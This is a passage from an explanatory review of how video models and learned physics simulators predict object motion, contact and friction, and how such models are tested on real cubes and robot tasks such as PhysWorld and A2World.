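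None of these three studies tested Google DeepMind's Genie models, which generate worlds that a user can explore interactively. According to Oh, the original Genie approach learns actions and dynamics from video, without an explicit physical model. *ACWM-Phys* notes that Genie 3 focuses mainly on moving through a scene, with little direct handling of objects, so it would need different tests from those used for falling or colliding balls.

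### Why failures of released models are hard to trace

When a released model gets free fall wrong, the error has many possible causes. Its training videos may contain few clean falls, or many in slow motion. Its video compression may blur small movements, or the model may have processed the image or instructions incorrectly. Nobody outside the company can tell whether a test scene requires interpolation or extrapolation. The failure also can't show that built-in forces would have helped, because there is no model with those forces and the same training data to compare it with.

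Success is just as hard to interpret. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that an apple in a generated video may fall because the model has captured the physics of the scene or only because the prompt described the fall. A related problem is that a model may have been pretrained on videos much like those in the test, which is partly why Kang and colleagues trained theirs from scratch.

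Researchers can learn more from a released model by changing its input systematically, as Li and colleagues did by shaking the ceiling above a lamp. Such tests show how the model behaves, but not whether its size, data or architecture is responsible.

### The case for scale, and its limits

The argument for scale is that broad enough training data would cover nearly every scene that matters in practice, so the network would only have to interpolate. The experiments by Kang and colleagues support this, since narrowing a gap in the training speeds restored correct predictions and adding templates cut implausible videos from 67 to 10 percent. Broad pretraining can also help with new layouts, as it seems to have done when the lamp videos showed three lamps instead of one.

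Working from pixels also lets researchers use one architecture for different kinds of objects and materials, as *ACWM-Phys* did for cubes, cloth, water and robot arms. With a force model, someone has to decide what the objects are and which of them interact, which is difficult for a crumpled cloth.

Each additional quantity that can vary makes it harder for training data to cover new scenes. Suppose the quantities are independent and the training data cover the middle 90 percent of each one's values. With one quantity, 90 percent of new scenes are in range. With ten, only 35 percent are in range for all of them, and with twenty, 12 percent. Kang and colleagues note that for a robot these quantities include object speeds, joint positions, camera angles, backgrounds and goals. Learning separate rules for separate parts of a scene would ease the problem, but the six-template result suggests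 that a video model does not readily learn such rules from a few combinations.

Collecting more ordinary video also does little for rare conditions, because footage of common conditions grows along with footage of rare ones. Some of the relevant quantities are also hard or impossible to see in video. Kang and colleagues found that their models made mistakes when a difference of about one pixel decided whether a ball fitted through a gap. A structured model needs those quantities too, and its predictions can be badly wrong if its equations have the wrong form. But a correct equation also covers speeds and combinations that nobody recorded.

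It is still unclear how much that advantage shrinks as training data grow. A direct test would be to train a force model and a video model on the same recordings, repeat this with increasingly large training sets, and compare how quickly their errors outside the training range fall. Neither Kang and colleagues nor *ACWM-Phys* included a model that learns forces. Xiao and colleagues compared models with different amounts of structure but kept the training budget fixed.

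## Real objects: contact, perception and robots

A model that predicts simulated balls and blocks well may still fail on a real cube thrown onto a table. Most simulated tests make three difficulties milder than they are in reality. First, hard objects change velocity almost instantly when they collide. Second, a robot must estimate objects' positions and velocities from camera images, whereas Neural Force Field received them from simulators of rigid, deterministic scenes. Third, friction, mass and stiffness are invisible and vary between objects.

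### When velocity jumps

Suppose a ball hits a wall at 1 m/s and bounces back at the same speed, so its velocity changes by 2 m/s. If the contact lasts 0.2 s, the average acceleration is 10 m/s², about the same as gravity. A hard ball and a hard wall might touch for only 0.001 s, which makes the average 2,000 m/s². With constant deceleration, the ball stops after 5 cm in the first case and after 0.25 mm in the second. A network that computes force from position would have to output zero force when the ball is just short of the wall, and a force about 200 times the ball's weight a fraction of a millimetre later.

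A spring shows how steep a smooth force has to be. If a ball of mass $m$ bounces off a spring of stiffness $k$, the contact lasts half an oscillation, so a contact of duration $T$ requires

$$\frac{k}{m}=\left(\frac{\pi}{T}\right)^2.$$

This gives about 250 per second squared for a contact lasting 0.2 s and about 10 million for one lasting 0.001 s. At the higher stiffness, an error of 0.01 mm in the ball's position changes its acceleration by about 100 m/s². The integration steps must also be much shorter than the contact, as in the thin-wall example.

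Recordings seldom show the contact force. *Benchmarking Rigid Body Contact Models* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) includes a set of simulated tosses with frames about 7 ms apart. A 1 ms contact can fall entirely between two frames, in which case the data show only the change in velocity. A model that takes one step per frame can reproduce the bounce with an average acceleration of about 300 m/s² over that step. It then learns only the result of the collision, which is easier than learning the force during it.

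### Leaving the jump to a fixed rule

One remedy is to let networks learn only smooth quantities and have a fixed rule produce the jump. Pfrommer, Halm and Posa (2020), in *ContactNets*, train networks to output the signed distance between two bodies, which is positive when they are apart and negative when they overlap. Other outputs describe how a body's motion moves its contact points. For a ball of radius $r$ whose centre is at height $h$, the signed distance to the floor is $\phi=h-r$, which changes smoothly as the ball falls. If $\lambda$ is the strength of the contact force, rigid contact requires

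$$\phi\ge0,\qquad\lambda\ge0,\qquad\phi\lambda=0.$$

Bodies can't overlap, and the floor can push a body but not pull it, and only when the two are touching. The method's training loss uses these rules and the principle that friction removes energy as fast as it can, so training doesn't have to differentiate through the abrupt motion itself. After training on 60 seconds of real data, the method predicted realistic impacts and objects that stick in place.

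Rubanova and Sanchez-Gonzalez (2022) describe a related approach, in which a constraint-based simulator searches for a next state that satisfies every constraint, without needing to compute a force. For example, one constraint is that a bowling ball and a pin can't overlap.

### Learning the jump from data

Learned models may not need built-in rules for contact. In *Graph network simulators can learn discontinuous, rigid contact dynamics*, Allen, Lopez Guevara and colleagues (2023) tested the common claim that deep networks need special modules for contact. Their general-purpose graph network had no contact-specific assumptions, but it learned the sudden changes in motion at contact in both simulated and real data. Trained on only 8 to 16 trajectories, it predicted the tosses of a real cube more accurately than highly engineered robotics simulators.

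The network still has a good deal of physical structure. It represents the cube as a mesh of points, computes an acceleration for each point and integrates these to get the new positions. It then fits a rigid cube to those points, so the shape cannot distort. When the researchers changed only what the network outputs, accelerations gave the best predictions of the real cube, velocities were somewhat worse and positions were much worse. Replacing the mesh with a single position and orientation for the whole cube made the predictions very poor.

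This is unusually direct evidence from a real object, because the comparison changes only the network's output. It supports second-order structure but not a built-in contact rule. However, the test tosses used the same cube and table as the training tosses, so the results are weak evidence about transfer to new scenarios.

A modeller can also learn only the contact and model the rest with known equations. *Learning Differentiable Tensegrity Dynamics using Graph Neural Networks* (2024) does this for a robot made of rods and cables. A graph network handles contact with the ground, and the equations cover the motors and passive forces.

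Guo and colleagues compared three approaches on more varied objects. One was a conventional simulator, MuJoCo, with fitted contact parameters. Another was a graph network, and the third was a hybrid in which a network predicts friction and a solver computes the rest of the contact force. The data came from a different simulator, Bullet, which handles contact differently from MuJoCo. This difference imitates the mismatch between a simulator and the real world.

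No approach was best throughout. As the cubes became bouncier, the position errors of the fitted simulator and the hybrid rose, while the graph network's stayed fairly constant. Rotation errors rose quickly for all three. With up to five cubes in a scene, the graph network let moving cubes sink into each other much more than into the floor. Guo and colleagues suggest that cubes can hit each other anywhere and from any direction, so each kind of collision is rare in the training data, while contact with the floor always happens at the same height. A rule against overlap doesn't depend on how often a collision occurs in the data, which is an advantage when a new scene contains more objects. The benchmark doesn't measure that advantage directly, because each model was tested on the type of scene it trained on.

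### From a cube to a bowl of 512 spheres

A scanned shoe can have thousands of surface points, compared with a cube's eight corners. Checking only points can also miss a contact, for example when the edge of one box lands in the middle of another's lid. FIGNet (Face Interaction Graph Network) therefore computes interactions between the triangular faces of two meshes. This can take a lot of computation, because two objects with 1,000 faces each have up to a million pairs of faces.

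Rubanova, Lopez-Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *Learning rigid-body simulators over implicit shapes for large-scale scenes and vision*, avoid the pairs by training a small network for each object. This network gives the signed distance $f(y)$ from any point $y$ to the object's surface. The closest surface point is then

$$y^*=y-f(y)\,\nabla f(y),$$

where $\nabla f$ points in the direction in which the distance grows fastest. For a point 3 cm above a table, $f$ is 0.03 m and $\nabla f$ points straight up, so $y^*$ lies on the table directly below. Each surface point needs only one such query per nearby object, however detailed that object is. A graph network then predicts an acceleration for every surface point, and the simulator integrates it and restores the rigid shape.

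The model, SDF-Sim, was trained on simulated scenes with 3 to 10 household objects. On new scenes of this kind, its average position error was 0.24 m for objects that travelled 4.92 m on average. This error was slightly higher than that of FIGNet\*, a version of FIGNet that needs less memory. Rubanova and colleagues then dropped up to 512 spheres into a bowl. FIGNet and FIGNet\* ran out of memory at roughly 140 to 160 spheres, while SDF-Sim simulated all 512.

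In scenes small enough for every model to simulate, SDF-Sim was more accurate than FIGNet\*, although neither was trained on spheres. The original FIGNet was the most accurate, probably because its training objects included a sphere. The increase from 10 objects to 512 is far larger than in the N-body task, but it may be easier to handle. Like the Neural Physics Engine, SDF-Sim models interactions only between objects within a set distance of each other, and a sphere in a full bowl touches only a few others.

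### From images to positions and velocities

Many experiments with real objects simplify perception. In *Few-Shot Neural Differentiable Simulator*, Huang, Luo and colleagues (2026) pushed 3D-printed cubes across a table and tracked them with four cameras at 60 frames per second. Printed markers on the cubes made their positions and orientations easy to measure.

Even small measurement errors matter, because velocity and acceleration come from differences between frames. Suppose each position has an independent random error of 1 mm. At 60 frames per second, a velocity computed from two successive positions has a typical error of

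$$\sqrt2\times0.001\times60\approx0.08\ \text{m/s},$$

and an acceleration computed from three has one of

$$\sqrt6\times0.001\times60^2\approx8.8\ \text{m/s}^2,$$

nearly as large as gravity. Force models therefore usually learn by comparing predicted positions with recorded ones over a stretch of time, not by matching measured accelerations. A wrong starting velocity still carries through the whole rollout. At 0.08 m/s, it puts a freely moving object 8 cm off course after one second.

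Ehsani, Tulsiani and colleagues (2020), in *Use the Force, Luke!*, used simulated motion to infer forces from 174 videos of people handling eight known objects. A network predicts where the fingers touch and how hard they push, and a simulator applies these forces. Training reduces the gap between the simulated and filmed motion. The researchers compared points marked in the image because their estimates of each object's position and orientation in space were noisy.

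A model can match an object's motion and still get some of the forces wrong. If two fingers squeeze a can from opposite sides, their sideways pushes cancel, so a gentle grip and a firm one can produce the same motion. A robot that misjudges the grip force may drop the can or crush it.

In real scenes, object shapes also have to be recovered from images. *Scaling Face Interaction Graph Networks to Real World Scenes* (2024) reports that FIGNet\*, trained in simulation with exact meshes, still worked with noisy meshes reconstructed from camera views. Rubanova and colleagues reconstructed a real garden table and vase from photographs and simulated a virtual shoe falling onto them. The result looks realistic, but they had no recording of a real shoe to compare it with.

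### Friction that nobody can see

A block that starts sliding at speed $v$ on a level surface with friction coefficient $\mu$ stops after a distance of

$$d=\frac{v^2}{2\mu g}.$$

A block with an initial speed of 1 m/s slides 17 cm if the friction coefficient $\mu$ is 0.3 and 25 cm if $\mu$ is 0.2. A photograph of the block may look the same in both cases.

Huang, Luo and colleagues estimated the hidden contact properties by searching for the MuJoCo friction, stiffness and damping settings that best reproduced three recorded pushes. Each recording had about 20 frames, and together they covered roughly one second of motion. On 14 new pushes with different starting positions, the fitted settings reduced a combined error in position and orientation from 1.14 to 0.73.

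They then used the fitted simulator to generate 3,000 trajectories and trained a graph network on them. On the real pushes, the network was about as accurate as the fitted simulator and more accurate than Brax, a simulator designed for calculating gradients. It also did better than the same network trained on 3,000 rotated copies of the three real pushes. Rotation repeats the same collisions in new directions, whereas the simulator can produce new collisions. Huang, Luo and colleagues also tested the network on a cube striking an array of ten others, but they compared its prediction only with MuJoCo's, so this test would not reveal errors that the two share.

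If the network only roughly matches the simulator it was trained on, its main advantage is providing gradients, which a planner can use to calculate how a small change in a push would alter the outcome. Collision detection normally prevents this calculation because contacts appear and disappear abruptly. The researchers fix the list of possible contacts within each time step and include enough of them to allow for small movements. In a simulated task, a planner using these gradients took no more than ten rounds of adjustment to find a push that made one cube knock another to a target.

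A simulator's fitted parameters may not match the real properties of the objects. Guo and colleagues point out that researchers usually fit parameters to improve the simulator's predictions, not to discover those properties. For example, a friction coefficient that is slightly too high might compensate for an error in the contact rule on one set of pushes but make predictions worse on another.

Without recorded motion, a model has to guess an object's physical properties from its appearance. *Generalized Dynamics Generation towards Scannable Physical World Model* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a network that infers the material properties of soft and rigid objects from a 3D scan. This can work when appearance reveals those properties, as it may for rubber and steel, but not for the opaque bottle in Luo and colleagues' example.

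### A robot that practises in a reconstructed scene

Mao, He and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Learning from a Physical World Model*, tested whether an explicit physical model helps a real robot. Their system, PhysWorld, receives one image with depth information and a written command, such as to put a book on a shelf. It works in four steps:

1. A video generator, mainly Google's Veo 3, produces a video of the task.
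2. The system reconstructs the scene in three dimensions, including the hidden sides of objects. A vision-language model supplies typical masses and friction coefficients for each type of object.
3. In a physics simulator, the robot practises moving the object along the path shown in the video. It starts from a standard grasp and a planned motion, and learns corrections to them.
4. The real robot carries out the result.

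The physics here comes from a conventional simulator, so PhysWorld has more built-in structure than a model that learns forces. The researchers compared it with RIGVid, which follows the object's path in a generated video without a physical model. Each method made ten attempts at each of ten tasks. The last row is what remains after the other outcomes, on the assumption that the reported failure rates are shares of all attempts:

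| Outcome | RIGVid | PhysWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 67% | 82% |
| Failed grasp | 18% | 3% |
| Failed tracking | 5% | 0% |
| Faulty reconstruction | None | 7% |
| Dynamics (remainder) | 10% | 8% |

The 15-point lead is about 2.5 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Nearly all of the lead comes from better grasping and tracking, though reconstruction errors offset part of that gain. Failures in the dynamics category hardly changed. The simulator seems to have helped mainly by giving the robot somewhere to practise, which RIGVid lacks.

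Other choices made an even larger difference. The robot shelved the book in 90 percent of attempts when it imitated the book's motion in the video, but in only 30 percent when it imitated the hand's. For putting a shoe in a box, the figures were 80 and 10 percent. Mao and colleagues say this is because hands often move inconsistently in generated videos. The video generator mattered too. They could reliably recover object positions from 70 percent of Veo 3's videos, but from only 2 percent of Cosmos-2B's.

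### A video model that learns from robot actions

The opposite approach is to learn the effects of actions from very many recordings. In *Learning Transferable Dynamics Priors from Action to World Modeling*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained A2World, a video model, on about 2.16 million robot trajectories. The model has 2.5 billion parameters and no built-in objects, masses or forces. It generates the next 20 frames from one image per camera and the robot's next 20 actions.

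The researchers adapted A2World to their own two-armed robot and used it to test *policies*, the programs that choose a robot's actions. They ran each policy about 25 times on the real robot and 64 times inside the model. Across eight comparisons, the real and simulated success rates had a correlation of 0.965, but with so few comparisons the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.81 to 0.99. A model that overestimated every success rate by 20 percentage points could also still have a correlation of 1, so the result supports using A2World to rank policies more than using it to predict how often each will succeed.

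In an ablation, one version of A2World trained on the same robot recordings, but with written instructions instead of actions. The researchers then adapted both versions to their robot and measured the mismatch between the robot's commands and the motion in the generated videos. The mismatch was 0.72 for the version trained with actions and 0.93 for the version trained with text. Cosmos-Predict2, a general video model without this extra robot training, scored 0.80 after the same adaptation. More robot video therefore helped the model follow commands only when it came with the actions that caused the motion. An instruction such as "pick up the cup" fits many possible movements, while a sequence of arm positions specifies the movement much more precisely.

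Huang, Zhang and colleagues also turned the model into a policy and tested it on simulated tasks altered in features such as camera, lighting, layout and starting position. The policy succeeded in 88.5 percent of attempts after training with actions, 85.8 percent after training with text, and 80.2 percent when it started from the general video model. These tests measure transfer to new appearances and arrangements, and none isolates a change in mass or friction.

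### No shared test yet

Neither robot study compares a physics-based model with an action-conditioned video model on the same task. PhysWorld compares its method with ones that have no physical model, and A2World compares its model with other learned models. Their success rates are not comparable either, because they come from different robots doing different tasks, such as wiping a whiteboard and inserting a memory module into a computer.

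Robot trials have a clear advantage over prediction benchmarks because their results reflect all the errors that affect the task, such as a misjudged distance or a slipping grip, and only those errors. But PhysWorld and A2World differ in perception, training data and control as well as dynamics, so even a large performance gap between them on a shared task would not show which kind of dynamics model is better.

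A more informative trial would keep the robot, cameras and planner the same, swap only the dynamics model, and change something physical, such as the object's weight. The inputs would still be hard to match, because a physics-based model needs shapes, masses and contact properties, which someone has to measure or estimate, while a video model starts from the images. Giving the physics-based model exact values would hide its main practical weakness, which is the need to obtain them. If it had to estimate them from the same images, a failure could come from bad estimates even when the equations were right.
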